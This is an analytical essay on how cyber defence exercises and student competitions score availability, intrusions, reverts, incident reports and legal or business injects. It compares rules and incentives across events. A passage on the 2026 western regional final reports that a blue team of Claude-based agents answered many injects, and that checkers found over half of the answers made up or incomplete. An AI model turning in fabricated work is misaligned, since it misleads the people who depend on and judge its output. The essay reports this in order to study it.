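The user simulation team also rated each blue team after the exercise. Its members gave marks from 0 to 5 for how well the blue team resolved problems, how friendly it was, whether they enjoyed working with it and whether they would recommend it to colleagues. The table shows these ratings, which appear to be totals out of 20, beside the official scores that Tammsoo reports.

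| Team | Availability | Usability | Simulated users' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 16,368 | 9,120 | 17.13 |
| H | 14,908 | 8,411 | 12.43 |
| J | 15,634 | 9,752 | 17.00 |
| P | 16,463 | 10,371 | 13.88 |
| Average of all 18 teams | 15,420 | 8,667 | not reported |

These four teams differed more in usability than in availability. The gap between P and H was 1,960 points in usability and 1,555 in availability. Team P had the highest usability score of the four despite its overzealous filter, so either the filter did limited damage or the team corrected it quickly.

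The simulated users, however, were less pleased with P than with F or J. One reason may be that their ratings, unlike the usability score, also cover how the team treated people. The P member who dealt with users had a language model write quick replies, and P said afterwards that a dedicated support team would have reduced delays. Teams F and J both had people assigned to users' tickets, but so did P, according to another answer in the interviews. Four teams are too few to tell what made the difference. The ratings earned no points, so a team that wanted to win had little reason to spend time being friendly.

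## Scoring intrusions and damage to data

A service can pass every check and please its users while an intruder copies its database. No program can reliably detect this, so organisers ask the red team to prove each intrusion, usually with flags. In the contests at Iowa State University, each blue team keeps flag files on its own servers, and the red team tries to copy them to prove that it could read the team's data. The red team also tries to plant its own flags in places the white team has chosen, to prove that it could change the data.

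Iowa State University's *ICDC 2025 Scenario* (2025) lists the flag locations for a server that manages everyone's accounts. The red team could plant flags by creating a new user or writing to the administrator's folder. The flag it was meant to steal was in a Windows system folder, which ordinary accounts can normally read, so the red team needed fewer privileges to steal a flag than to plant one.

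The blue team loses 100 points for each flag stolen or planted. Flags make up 20% of the total score, as much as service checks or user checks, although ISEAGE once gave them more weight than any other category. Deleting a flag doesn't help, because the organisers treat a missing flag as stolen unless the team can prove it is there. Teams also may not encrypt a flag or protect it more strictly than the files around it. Attackers might take passwords or financial records instead of flags, so ISEAGE deducts flag points for each of those too.

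### Equal penalties and penalties graded by harm

If every flag is worth the same, defenders should start with the flags that are easiest to protect. Suppose each flag is worth 100 points, and an hour's work can secure either two flags on a print server or one on the server that manages accounts. Securing the print server saves 100 more points, even though an attacker who controls the accounts can probably get into everything else.

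Organisers can avoid this by basing penalties on the harm done. National CyberWatch Center's *Preparing for the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC)*, a guide for student teams, lists the deductions at the 2012 Mid-Atlantic regional contest.

| What the red team obtained | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Administrator ("root") access to a machine | 100 |
| Ordinary user access to a machine | 25 |
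| User names and passwords | 50 |
| One or more sensitive files | 25 |
| Customers' credit card numbers | 50 |
| Customers' names, addresses and card numbers | 200 |
| Encrypted customer data | 25 |

The deductions add up, except that only the highest level of access counts in any one attack. A team loses 350 points if an intruder gains root access, copies the passwords and takes readable customer records. It loses 175 if it has encrypted the records and the intruder doesn't find the key. Unlike the flags at Iowa State, this scoring gives students a strong reason to encrypt customer data early, which is also good practice in a real company.

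A graded list only works as well as the organisers' guesses about harm. Under the 2012 list, the plans for a company's next product would presumably count as a sensitive file, so losing them would carry a 25-point penalty, even though the loss might ruin the company.

Locked Shields sorts successful attacks by their route (web, network or client-side). In 2024 the average team lost about 8,900 points across the three categories, according to the figures in Tammsoo. A trainer can tell from these categories which sub-team had trouble. But a large loss in the web category could mean defaced pages, stolen data or both, and these need different repairs.

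### Charging once or for as long as the intruder stays

At the 2012 contest, the red team could score only once for each method on each machine, even if it came back by the same route half an hour later. The rule forced the attackers to vary their methods, but it also changed which holes were worth closing. Suppose ten servers have the same flaw and the attackers have used it to gain root access to one. Closing the hole on the other nine could save the defenders up to 900 points, while closing it on the first would save no points for access, even though the intruder might still use it to steal data or stop a service.

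Organisers could instead deduct points for every hour an intruder keeps access. At 20 points an hour (an invented figure), a team that removes the intruder after one hour loses 20 points, and a team that takes eight hours loses 160. Defenders then have a reason to search for intruders they haven't noticed. This scoring is also closer to real life, where an intruder with more time can usually do more damage. But it requires knowing when the access ended, so the red team must keep testing old break-ins when it could be attempting new ones.

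The US National Security Agency found a compromise for its Cyber Defense Exercise, in which students at military academies built and defended their own networks. Under the *CDX 2017 Exercise Directive*, a program placed tokens, which worked like flags, on servers and workstations and regularly replaced them. Every team began each six-hour period with a score of 100% for confidentiality and integrity. If the attackers copied a token, the team lost 25%. If they altered one or gained root access, it lost 50%, since root access lets an intruder change anything on the machine. The organisers scored servers and workstations separately, with weights of 70% and 30%.

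In one of the directive's examples, the red team succeeds eight times in three hours, but three are repeats and don't count. The other five are four thefts, from three services and one workstation, and one alteration on the same workstation. Servers and workstations each lose 75%, so the defending team's score for the period is 25%.

Attackers who still had access when a new period began could take a new token and impose the loss again. A team with a root-level intruder on one server lost 35% of its confidentiality and integrity score for that period. This score was spread over nine periods and made up 30% of the total, so the team lost about 1.2% of the final score per period, or 10.5% if the intruder stayed for all nine.

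The periods also created deadlines. A team that found such an intruder at 10:30 could wait until 15:30 to act without losing more points for that breach, but a team that found one at 15:55 had only five minutes before the next period began.

NSA announced these scores only at the end of each period to avoid alerting the defenders. If a team's score fell at the moment of a break-in, the team could detect intrusions by watching the scoreboard, and it would learn to rely on a warning that no real company gets.

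### Limits on what a team can lose

NSA capped deductions at 100%. Two root-level intrusions on servers removed the entire server part of the score, and a third deducted nothing more until the next period. In the north-eastern student contest, NECCDL applies the limit to the whole event and lets the red team take away at most half of the points that a team could earn from services and injects.

Suppose a team could earn 10,000 points and the red team could take away at most 5,000. A team that has lost 4,900 can lose only another 100 to intrusions, and once it has lost the full 5,000, further intrusions bring no deductions. Closing a hole then earns points only if it helps to keep a service running or finish an inject. A team trying to maximize its score will stop looking for intruders and keep its services up, even on machines that the attackers control, whereas a real company would still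 have customer data to protect.

A cap on penalties still has benefits. Without one, a team that lost most of its network in the first hour might have no hope of recovering and little reason to continue. A cap also limits how much one very good attacker can affect the ranking. Organisers could keep these benefits by reducing the penalty for later intrusions without letting it reach zero.

The weight of the whole category can have a similar effect. National CyberWatch Center's *2025 Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Qualifier Team Packet* (2025) gives intrusions and incident reports a combined 10–20% of the score, while uptime and injects are worth 35–50% each. A short-staffed team would score best by assigning most of its people to services and injects from the start.

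### Team F's unpatched websites

Team F made a similar choice without any cap. Its sandboxed websites stayed up in 2024 but remained open to defacement and theft. The team member Tammsoo interviewed said the attackers never got beyond the web applications into the rest of the network.

This is sound defence if a website contains only public information and the team can quickly restore a defaced page. It also makes sense as a temporary measure when the team can't close every hole in time, because an intruder confined to one application does less damage than one who can move around the network. It is much worse for a site that stores medical records, since no repair can make stolen records secret again. A site that publishes election results or emergency instructions may do less harm offline than displaying false information.

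The strategy did not clearly lead to a better score. Team F lost 2,150 points to web attacks, somewhat less than the average of 2,576, but teams J and P lost only 679 and 962. Team P also had slightly better availability than team F. Team J also isolated its web applications, using containers, and put a filter in front of them. A team with enough people can therefore combine isolation with other protection.

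Team F was the smallest of the four teams, and its interviewee thought it could have used up to thirty more people. Its strategy looks more like a response to understaffing than an attempt to collect availability points, though one interview isn't enough to be sure.

Student teams generally don't have this option. NCCDC forbids them to move a scored service or put it in a container unless an inject or the local rules allow it. They have to secure the service where it is, which gives them more practice repairing software and less isolating it.

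### Unequal attackers

All these penalties depend on what the attackers manage to do and what they report. In *NCCDC Nationals 2026*, a red team member who writes as qweary describes taking over one student team's Windows network within 15 minutes of the start, then forging a "golden ticket", a credential that gives access to the whole network. The defenders' actions forced qweary to forge it again more than once. The red team's accepted reports against these students totaled over 2,500 points, which qweary considers about average for the attackers at that final. An equally able blue team might have lost more or less, depending on who attacked it and how diligently that person wrote reports.

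The order of the attacks also matters. In 2024, team J had prepared a script to stop client-side attacks, but nobody ran it because of a misunderstanding, and the attacks of the first phase succeeded. If the red team had scheduled them for the second day, team J might have noticed its mistake in time. Returning players who know that the Locked Shields attackers tend to leave attacks on availability until last can also safely postpone some of their work.

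A team loses no points when an intruder gets in but takes no flag and files no report. This is sometimes fair. Team J's firewalls stopped malicious programs on its machines from contacting the attackers, so the intrusion was of little use to them. But if an intruder has a working backdoor and runs out of time to use it, the team still gets the same score as one that kept everyone out.

ISEAGE partly makes up for this by having the attackers mark each team at the end, for 10% of the total score. They give up to 100 points for security measures that would work in a real organisation and up to 100 for responding sensibly to attacks. A team can lose marks for blocking large ranges of addresses or repeatedly forcing users off the system. The marks cover weaknesses that nobody had time to exploit, but they are subjective, and the attackers will know some networks better than others.

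Scores are also more comparable when every team faces the same attacks. NSA required its red team to make a good-faith attempt to use each technique against every blue team, and it held a mock exercise about six weeks before the event. Locked Shields uses timed objectives, workshops for attackers and automated attacks. The organisers can tell from event logs whether the automated attacks succeeded, and human attackers carry out the more complicated ones.

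These measures make an exercise less realistic. Real attackers concentrate on the victims who are easiest to rob, whereas the NSA's attackers had to spend time on techniques that might work against only one team. A scripted attack may fail because a defender has moved a file, when a person would look for it elsewhere. Tammsoo cites a study by Holm and Sommestad which suggests that automated attacks can be about as believable and balanced as ones that people plan. Even so, defenders still benefit from putting small obstacles in the way of a script that can't change its approach.

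Preparation also gives the attackers knowledge that real intruders rarely have, which is why team F considered patching nearly useless. If an attacker knows only two of twenty holes, closing those two keeps the attacker out. An exercise with fully informed attackers is fairer to the blue teams, but it makes isolation look more effective and patching less effective than they would be against most real intruders.

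### The price of a revert

Reverting a machine can remove an intruder without anyone finding out how the intruder got in. If reverts carried no penalty, a team could reset every machine on a timer and never investigate. A penalty gives defenders a reason to look for the cause first, but if it is too high, they keep working on machines they should have given up, as some participants did at Locked Shields in 2017.

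In NSA's exercise, a team that reverted a machine lost one hour of that machine's availability points. An hour of availability for a team's entire network was worth less than 1% of the final score, so the penalty for reverting one of, say, seven services was only about 0.1%. A team lost about 1.2% if a root-level intruder stayed into another period. If we ignore the time needed to repair the restored machine, reverting was worthwhile even with a one-in-ten chance of removing such an intruder. The penalty was therefore too small to encourage much investigation.

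NECCDL's deductions have a different effect because they rise as a team makes more requests. It deducts 30, 30, 60, 90 and 150 points for the first five reverts if the team makes no other penalized requests. If removing an intruder by hand takes three hours and loses the team 60 points, the team should revert the first two machines, can choose either method for the third, and should clean any others by hand. Password resets start at 10 points but also count as requests, so a team that has already made two penalized resets loses 60 points for its first revert.

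The restored machine has all its original vulnerabilities, and the attackers probably remember them. David Cowen, who led the red team at the national student final in 2013, warned that attackers also know the team must put the machine back online quickly. National CyberWatch Center adds that red teams have sometimes broken in so early that the saved copies already contained their way back in. A team that reverts without investigating may therefore be penalized for the revert and then lose points to the same intruder again.

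At Locked Shields in 2024, teams F and P each lost 350 points for reverts, while H and J lost none. The average team lost more than 3,500 points to client-side attacks alone, so a team that tried to save points by not reverting a badly infected machine was probably making a mistake.

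## Scoring incident reports

Besides penalising reverts, organisers can encourage a blue team to investigate an intrusion by scoring its incident reports. Some organisers award separate points for each report. Others use win-back points, which return part of what a team lost to an attack if the team can explain what happened.

### Separate points and win-back points

Locked Shields awards separate points for incident reports. Each team submits two reports in each of the four phases, so 16 teams produce 128 reports in two days. The yellow team grades several aspects of each report from 0 to 12. According to *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*, the organisers chose this scale because some groups of judges wanted two grades to choose from and others wanted three or four. A group that wants three grades can use 0, 6 and 12, and one that wants four can use 0,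 4, 8 and 12. A team that has kept every attacker out still has something to report, because commanders need to know how the defence is holding up.

The contests at Iowa State University use both kinds of points. ISEAGE collects intrusion reports at set times, typically 9:30, 12:30 and 15:00, and marks each out of 25, with up to 8 points for repairs, 7 for detail, 5 for evidence and 5 for analysis. A printout of a log file earns nothing. The statement "No Intrusions Detected" earns points only if the team adds evidence for it, so a team that detects no intrusions can still score by showing what it checked.

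Intrusion reports make up 5% of the total score. A team that loses a 100-point flag can also win back up to 50 points by describing how the attackers got in, how they took or planted the flag, and how the team will prevent a repeat. The red team grades the description. Flags make up 20% of the total score, so a team that lost every flag could in principle win back 10%, twice what all its intrusion reports are worth. ISEAGE now bars teams from recovering points for flags they never put in place. Its older guide had no such rule, which may have let a team that forgot a flag recover half the loss by describing an attack that never happened.

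Under the national rules of NCCDC, the American student competition, an incident report can only win back lost points, and there is no partial credit. A report has to cover the addresses involved, the timeline, any cracked passwords, the access the attackers gained, the damage, and a plan for repairs. A team that knows which password the attackers cracked but not what they did with it might win back 20 of the 50 points at Iowa State, but under the national rules it gets nothing until it finds out the rest. This gives teams a good reason to investigate thoroughly, but a team that has no time to finish is better off dropping the report, which leaves the cracked password unreported.

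Win-back points have two other drawbacks. They reward only reports about successful attacks, so a team earns nothing for describing an attack it blocked, even though in a real company that report could warn colleagues about to face the same attack. They also reduce the penalty for intrusions relative to downtime. The *CCDC Championship Preparation Guide* teaches students that they can never recover points lost to downtime, but that a good report can reduce a red team penalty by up to half.

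In the patching example from the section on availability, the team would lose 500 points to an intrusion. If it could count on winning back half of them, the chance of intrusion above which the patch is worth applying would double, from 39% to 78% under the 2018 Locked Shields formula and from 6% to 12% under a linear rule for uptime.

### When a report is worth writing

A team is rarely certain what happened, so it has to decide whether it knows enough to report. Suppose that a good report regains 50 points, a poor one loses the team another 25, and writing either takes effort that would have earned 10 points elsewhere. The 50 is the maximum at Iowa State, and the other two values are invented. If p is the chance that the team's account is right, the report gains on average

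50p − 25(1 − p) − 10 = 75p − 35 points.

The team should report only if p is above 47%. Without the penalty for poor reports, the average gain is 50p − 10, so the team should report if p is above 20%.

The national rule does not penalise poor incident reports, but the north-eastern contest does. NECCDL warns that very poor reports may increase a team's losses and advises students to submit only reports they are confident in. In NECCDL's *Red Team Advice*, the worst kind of "bogus incident" is a report of the organisers' own service checks as an attack. Students should also ask whether they caused the problem themselves with a faulty setting, and the penalty gives them a reason to do so before they write a report.

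This scoring also gives teams a reason to keep quiet about serious suspicions. Suppose a team sees a 30% chance that an intruder controls the server that manages everyone's accounts. Any manager would want to know this immediately, but the team scores best by saying nothing until it is surer. Organisers could avoid this by letting teams send a short, unscored alert and scoring only the full report that follows.

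### Templates and machine-written reports

The calculation assumes that a report takes real work. A team that fills in a template or has a language model write the text might give up only one point's worth of effort. The table shows how sure the team would then need to be.

| | Effort worth 10 points | Effort worth 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a poor report | 20% | 2% |
| A poor report loses 25 points | 47% | 35% |

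If poor reports carry no penalty and take almost no effort to write, a team gains by reporting nearly every odd event it sees. For suspicions with a 2% chance of being right, judges would have to read 49 false reports for every real attack. Even a modest penalty prevents most of these reports, and it works almost as well when a machine writes them.

Something similar happened in March 2026 at the western regional final of the student competition, where one blue team consisted of 30 to 40 agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) estimates that this team answered more injects, or business tasks, than all the other blue teams combined. The volunteers who checked the answers found over half of them nonsensical, made up or incomplete. This account comes from one of the attackers and doesn't concern incident reports, but incident reports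 would be no harder to mass-produce.

Templates are harder to object to, since companies use them too and they remind a tired student to record the time of an attack. The NECCDL's *NECCDC Incident Response Form* has fields for the systems and users affected, the root cause, the repair and the lessons learned, and a team can't fill in most of these without investigating. The executive summary is easier to fake. In the summary in NECCDL's *Sample IR Report*, only about three of the thirteen sentences are specific to the attack, which involved software that could keep restarting an important server. The others cover matters such as notifying stakeholders and planning a review, and a team could reuse most of them for a different intrusion.

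Executives need to know that the situation is under control, so a summary written for them may not need investigative detail. But judges should give few points for the summary and many for facts that only an investigation could produce, such as which account the intruder used and when. A language model can invent such details, so somebody has to check them. Judges can also ask the team to demonstrate a repair it claims to have made.

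Speed creates a related problem. The *Incident Response Playbook*, from the same website as the coaching guide, calls reports "direct score recovery" and sets out a three-minute routine. Students spend 30 seconds noticing the problem, 90 containing it and at least 60 analysing it, taking notes throughout. That may be enough time to find and disable a suspicious account, but probably not to discover what else the intruder left behind.

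Attackers can exploit the scoring of incident reports by planting decoys. At the western final, qweary put a conspicuous account called svc_backup on all of the AI team's machines and hid better backdoors elsewhere. The AI team found the account and boasted about it in a printed letter to the red team. The letter also claimed seven incident reports. A judge could have confirmed that a report about the decoy was accurate, but the intruder would still have been in the network. At the national final in April, qweary had root access to eight Linux machines belonging to a strong student team and several hidden ways to keep it, none of which the students found in time. Organisers could hold back part of the win-back points until the intruder has been locked out for, say, two hours.

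### Reporting an intrusion that nobody has counted

The organisers may also learn from a report about an intrusion they had missed. Suppose they deduct 100 points for every intrusion they learn about and return 50 for a good report. If the red team has already recorded the attack, reporting it gains the team 50 points. If nobody has recorded it, reporting it loses the team 50, because the report triggers the 100-point deduction. If the effort of reporting is worth 10 points to the team, then even a team that is certain of its account gains from reporting only when there is more than a 60% chance that the organisers already know or will find out anyway.

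The student rules don't settle whether this can happen. NCCDC and NECCDL present reports as a way to reduce a penalty but don't explain how they treat a reported attack that the red team never recorded. At Iowa State, a team can try to win back points for a flag only after it has lost the flag, so the attempt can't reveal an unrecorded loss.

Unrecorded intrusions are probably common. With the help of AI agents, qweary filed more than 30 successful attacks on the first day of the western final, compared with 5 to 10 in a whole event before. The volunteer who led the scoring staff then told the red team that, after that day, it should file only attacks that were new, creative or particularly damaging. A student who carefully wrote up a routine break-in on the second day might therefore have had no lost points to win back. Students also can't tell which attacks have already lost them points,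 because they have no running total.

The simplest remedy is to promise that a team will never lose points for an intrusion known only from its own report. An honest team then risks only the effort of writing the report, and should file one if there is at least a 20% chance that the attack is already on record. If the organisers also give at least 10 points for revealing an unrecorded intrusion, reporting never leaves the team worse off. The organisers would need to require proof, such as the intruder's files or confirmation from the attacker, or teams would invent intrusions to collect the bonus.

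Real companies face much the same choice, apart from any legal duty to notify. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that listed companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month an attack was discovered if the company had disclosed it, and by about 3.6% if the company had withheld it. They estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. These managers resemble the blue team that reports only what the organisers probably know.

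The larger fall doesn't show that hiding an attack makes things worse for a company. Managers may hide the most serious attacks, as the researchers believe, and investors may also punish the concealment itself. The data also exclude attacks that nobody discovered, and staying silent about those may have helped the company.

Aviation offers evidence on whether immunity encourages reporting. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for incidents they reported, kept the reports confidential and made it an offence not to report. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, records 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but the law introduced immunity, confidentiality and a duty to report all at once, so we can't tell how much immunity contributed.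 We also can't tell from these figures how many of the 980 reports were useful, which matters to judges who have to read everything they receive.

### Deadlines

A commander needs a report in time to act on it, so organisers usually set a deadline. ISEAGE does not grade late intrusion reports, but the document describing a team's network loses only 25% of its marks for every half hour it is late. If the same rule applied to intrusion reports, a perfect one that arrived ten minutes late would earn about 19 of the 25 points. This seems fairer to a team that was busy restoring a service, and Mäses and colleagues note that a delay of five or ten minutes might be quite appropriate in a real emergency.

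They also discuss reports that arrive too early. If a team can get full marks for a situation report submitted any time before the deadline, its best strategy is to write the report as soon as it has a spare moment, even if the situation will have changed by the time a commander reads it. They suggest giving few or no points to very early reports and allowing a short grace period after the deadline. Teams would then have a reason to report the current situation, but many would still be writing at the same time, and an attacker who knew the schedule could strike then.

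Fixed reporting times also delay urgent news. At Iowa State, a team that discovers an intruder at 9:35 earns no extra points for telling management before 12:30. The national student rules suit urgent news better because teams can submit reports whenever they are ready, but they don't reward speed. A team can finish its repairs first and write the report in a quiet hour. The delay will probably make the report more accurate but much less useful to anyone who had to make a decision in the meantime.

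### Checking the facts and the marks

Judges can compare a report with what the attackers recorded. ISEAGE requires its red team to keep a detailed account of every attack and publishes these accounts after the contest, so students can also see what they missed. At Locked Shields, the yellow team takes some of its evidence from the blue teams' own entries on the shared platform. These entries are weaker evidence than the attackers' notes, because a team that has misunderstood an attack will probably make the same mistake in its entries and its report.

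The attackers' notes are useful only if they are complete. Suppose a team is 90% sure of its account, but the red team has recorded only half of its successful attacks, and the judges score any report they can't confirm as a poor one. The team's report then has a 45% chance of being accepted, just below the 47% at which reporting becomes worthwhile, so even a well-informed team does better by staying silent. Judges should therefore ask the attackers about an unmatched report before they penalise it.

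At Iowa State, the attackers grade a team's attempt to win back flag points. They know best whether an explanation is right, but one attacker may be more generous than another, and ISEAGE itself calls the mark subjective. A second judge would make the grades more accurate. If one judge's grade on a 12-point scale is typically off by 2, the average of two independent judges' grades is typically off by about 1.4. Adding that judge would double the reading, to 256 readings for the 128 reports at Locked Shields. If both judges admire polished prose, they will still overrate a well-written template, so at least one of them should have the attackers' notes.

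Organisers can also reduce the harm from a harsh first mark by letting teams revise. In the Standoff contest, attackers submit reports to a jury, which can reject a report or return it for corrections, and which awards points once it accepts the report, according to Standoff 365's *Key information about cyberbattle reports for attackers*. Under the national student rule, the same option would give a team with an incomplete report a reason to look for what it had missed. Judges would have to limit the number of attempts, because a team could otherwise keep submitting guesses and use the judges' comments to find the answer.

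## Scoring legal, media and management tasks

Judges can check an incident report against the attackers' notes, but they have no such record for a legal opinion or a press statement. Good lawyers may disagree about the law, and good press officers may write quite different statements about the same attack. Organisers usually assign this work as injects and have experts grade it.

### Legal questions at Locked Shields

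The first editions of Locked Shields had no lawyers. Roobaert (2015), in the *NATO Legal Gazette*, writes that the organisers soon added legal, political and media work to make the decisions more like those in a real crisis. *Locked Shields 2013* (Kasak, 2013) reports that one or two legal advisers accompanied each ten-person blue team by that year. Some players now come from legal practice, including two attorneys from the Baltic law firm WIDEN who were on Tallinn University of Technology's legal team at a preparatory exercise in March 2026 (WIDEN, 2026).

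One 2017 scenario was an attack on a military airbase that caused fuel leaks and might later cause fires and explosions. *Laying down the (cyber) law* (2017), published by the NCI Agency, the NATO agency whose team won the legal part that year, lists some of the questions. May the victim take defensive measures beyond its own networks? May it use force to prevent the damage? Could the attack start an armed conflict? What if nobody is certain who the attackers are?

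A lawyer would probably start with attribution, deciding who is responsible, because the other answers depend on it. If criminals or activists caused the leak, the victim can turn to the police or sue for damages. If a state did it, the victim may be entitled to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the other state stop. Many cases fall in between, such as an attack by a group that a government tolerates but may not control. The lawyers may have to judge this from forensic data, so they need the technicians' help.

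The lawyers also have to estimate the harm. A state may use force in self-defence only against a sufficiently serious attack, and its response must be proportionate. If the lawyers overestimate the harm in the first hour, they may recommend a response that breaks the law.

Teams had limited time to answer, and the judges also assessed the clarity of their answers. A commander needs clear advice, but rewarding clarity can encourage false certainty. Roobaert notes that much of the law on cyber operations remains unsettled. "Yes, we may take countermeasures" is clearer than "yes, if the forensic evidence links the group to the government", but the second answer is better advice. Judges could avoid penalising qualified answers like this by grading reasoning and clarity separately.

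### Turning grades into points

Judges grade each aspect of a legal or media answer on the same 0–12 scale as incident reports, and a program converts the grades into points. Suppose an answer can earn 240 points for reasoning and 120 for clarity (invented figures). Grades of 8 and 12 would then give

(8/12 × 240) + (12/12 × 120) = 280 points.

The judges grade only the quality of each answer. The organisers set how much it counts, and can change the weights without having the answers regraded. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* points out another use for the separate grades. If a team does well on minor tasks but gets only half the points for an important one, it may have set the wrong priorities or lack a particular skill.

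A common scale doesn't make all grades comparable, though, because some panels use fewer of its steps than others. For an average answer to a task worth 360 points, a panel using three grades can give a 6, or 180 points. A panel using four has to choose between 4 (120 points) and 8 (240 points), and a panel using two can give only 0 or 360 points. With two grades, a team has no reason to improve an answer it expects to pass.

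A team also can't tell from a grade alone why it received it. After the 2022 exercise, one participant complained that "not all the reviews of the injects were well argumented". Detailed comments would help, but they take longer to write and may arrive after the team has answered the next question.

### Business tasks in student contests

Locked Shields also has routine management injects, but they hardly affect the result. In the north-eastern student contest, injects account for half the points a team can gain. They arrive as work orders, support tickets or messages from a supervisor. NECCDL warns that they may not specify exactly what the team should hand in, so students have to interpret the request or ask for clarification, as they would at work.

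NECCDL gives more points for injects that are complex or take longer, but doesn't tell teams how many. If points were proportional to the time needed, an hour of work would earn the same on any inject, and a team could sensibly start with the earliest deadline, since late work earns nothing. Hiding the values keeps teams from picking tasks that earn too many points for the effort, but it also makes it harder for students to learn what the company considers important.

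NECCDL scores some injects objectively and others by ranking the teams' answers. Suppose ten teams write a password policy, and the best earns ten points, the next nine, and so on down to one. A team with an adequate policy has a reason to keep improving it, even if the company would gain more from an hour spent on security. Ranking may be easier for judges when there is no single right answer, but it gives the best policy ten points even if all ten are poor.

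In the US Energy Department's 2024 CyberForce Competition, students defended a fictional wind power company. They could earn up to 10,000 points, including 1,000 for a video briefing to the company's executives, 1,000 for security documentation and 1,500 for a user survey (CyberForce Competition, *Overview, Rules, & Scoring*, 2024).

The video had to explain the business risks of a breach in five minutes. Volunteers playing the executives graded it from 0 to 4 on five criteria. The risks, the strategy for reducing them and the most urgent recommendations each counted for 30% of the grade. Presentation quality counted for 8%, and length and other formal requirements for 2%. The highest grade for explaining the risks required language that every executive could follow.

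Part of the difference between a 3 and a 4 for strategy was whether the team proposed two long-term measures or three. If the grades convert proportionally, moving from a 3 to a 4 is worth 75 points. Counting measures makes grading more consistent, but it gives a team with two good ideas a reason to add a weak third.

The video was due on 28 October, the day the students received instructions for accessing their network, so they had to recommend measures for a network they had barely seen, if at all. The organisers explained this in the story by saying that the company's understaffed administrators had not finished mapping the network. The task tests whether students can explain risks to executives, but no part of the video's score depends on whether they later follow their own recommendations.

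The security documentation is more closely connected to the defence. It was due on 4 November, five days before the attacks, and a quarter of its marks were for finding the vulnerabilities the organisers had built in and proposing a remedy for each. On the day of the attacks, scripts tested some of the machines and awarded points only if a vulnerability was gone and the service still worked. A team that described a repair without making it could earn marks for the document but no points from the scripts.

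For the survey, volunteers marked 13 statements about the company's website as true or false. One was that the accent colours should be gold, and another was that an ordinary user should not see the administrators' pages. If all the statements carry equal weight, each is worth about 115 points, so a team loses as many points for the wrong colour as for a fault that exposes customers' messages. Students also saw the statements in advance, so they knew exactly what to check.

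### Advice that nobody has to follow

Locked Shields treats legal and technical work largely as separate contests. A player interviewed by Allen (2023) described a legal track, a media track and a technical track. In 2015 the Czech team won the legal and media part, while a NATO team won the technical part. Separate scoring is fair to the lawyers, who don't lose points when a colleague configures a firewall badly, but it also lets a team earn full marks for legal advice that its technicians never read.

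Suppose the lawyers advise keeping a hacked machine's logs as evidence, but the technicians revert the machine and erase them. The legal judges may still give the advice a 12, and the technicians lose only the points for the revert. Separate panels can also miss contradictions. If a press officer publicly blames Crimsonia while the lawyers write that nobody knows who was responsible, each answer could earn a good grade unless somebody reads both.

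At Locked Shields, the technicians can't act on some legal advice because the rules forbid blue teams to attack anyone. An opinion on whether the victim may act beyond its own networks can therefore only be advice to Berylia's government. Other legal advice could affect the technicians' work. NCI Agency mentions blocking traffic from certain regions and collecting evidence that could support cooperation with foreign police.

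There is no good evidence on whether legal advisers have changed technical decisions during play. In *What LEGAD needs to know?*, Harašta (2020) analysed the reports written after Locked Shields from 2012 to 2018 to find out what legal advisers need to know for the exercise, not whether anyone followed their advice. In *Role of Lawyers in Cyber Exercises (RoLiCE)*, a University of Haifa research plan, Harašta proposed interviewing technical players about the role of lawyers and gave Locked Shields as an example of an exercise where lawyers' involvement is limited.

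*Using Wargaming to Model Cyber Defense Decision-Making* (Sarjakivi, Ihanus and Moilanen, 2024) comes closest to direct observation. The researchers observed the Finnish blue team during the 2023 exercise and could listen to any conversation on its voice system. In their model, leaders respond to unexpected events by considering the mission's priorities, the state of their own systems and intelligence about the attackers. Legal advice is not one of these inputs, but the law applies earlier, through the rules of engagement, which define what the team may do.

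This is weak evidence that lawyers had little influence. The researchers studied one team and concentrated on the people leading its operations, so they may have overlooked legal advice or left it out to keep the model simple. Organisers could find out more by recording when legal advice reaches the technicians and whether they then change their plans.

### Linking legal and technical scores

Basing the legal and media tasks on what happens in each team's network could make the advice matter. But this brings back the problem of the two equally good press officers, since a team that prevents the crisis has fewer chances to show how it would handle one. Mäses and colleagues call the team with the stronger defence TX and the other TY.

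The link can even let a team with a weak defence outscore one with a stronger defence. Suppose either team loses 60 points for each successful attack against it, then earns 80 on the legal or media task that follows. If TX suffers two such attacks and TY eight, TX gains 40 points overall and TY gains 160. If the organisers raised the penalty to 100, TX would be ahead by 120 points, but the tasks would still remove most of its advantage, which would be 600 points without them.

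They could also average each team's grades instead of adding up the points. TX and TY would get about the same result for communication, but TX's would be less reliable because it would average two grades, compared with eight for TY. A team that stopped every attack would have no grades to average.

The fairest solution is probably to give every team the same crisis. In the Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge, a policy contest, teams brief the EU's cybersecurity agency on how to respond to a fictional incident. GCSP's *Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge Intelligence Report I* (2025) gives them the background in writing. Teams can't avoid the crisis by defending well, but the contest has no technicians to carry out their advice.

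CyberForce's "assume breach" machines come closer to combining the two. The red team already has access to these machines, and the students may not change them without its instructions. The red team runs prepared attacks on them, and the students have an hour to investigate each attack and explain what happened. The attacks are worth up to 1,000 points in total. Locked Shields could base its legal questions on machines like these, perhaps by presenting them as a supplier's network that Berylia has asked the team to investigate. Even the best defenders would then have a real intrusion to advise on.

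Organisers could then use a follow-up inject to test whether the team acted on the advice. Suppose they first ask every legal team what evidence to keep from the supplier's machines. Two hours later, a prosecutor asks for the logs and a record of who has handled them. If the advice is worth up to 60 points and the evidence up to 40, a team with perfect advice that nobody followed earns 60. A team whose advice scores 8 out of 12, or 40 points, but whose technicians kept everything the prosecutor needs earns 80.

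The follow-up can't show that the lawyers made the difference, because some technicians save logs anyway. To test the lawyers' influence, organisers would need a case where good legal advice conflicts with technical habit, such as advice to leave a compromised machine untouched until somebody has copied its disk. Teams would also learn to expect the prosecutor's request, so it would have to vary from year to year.

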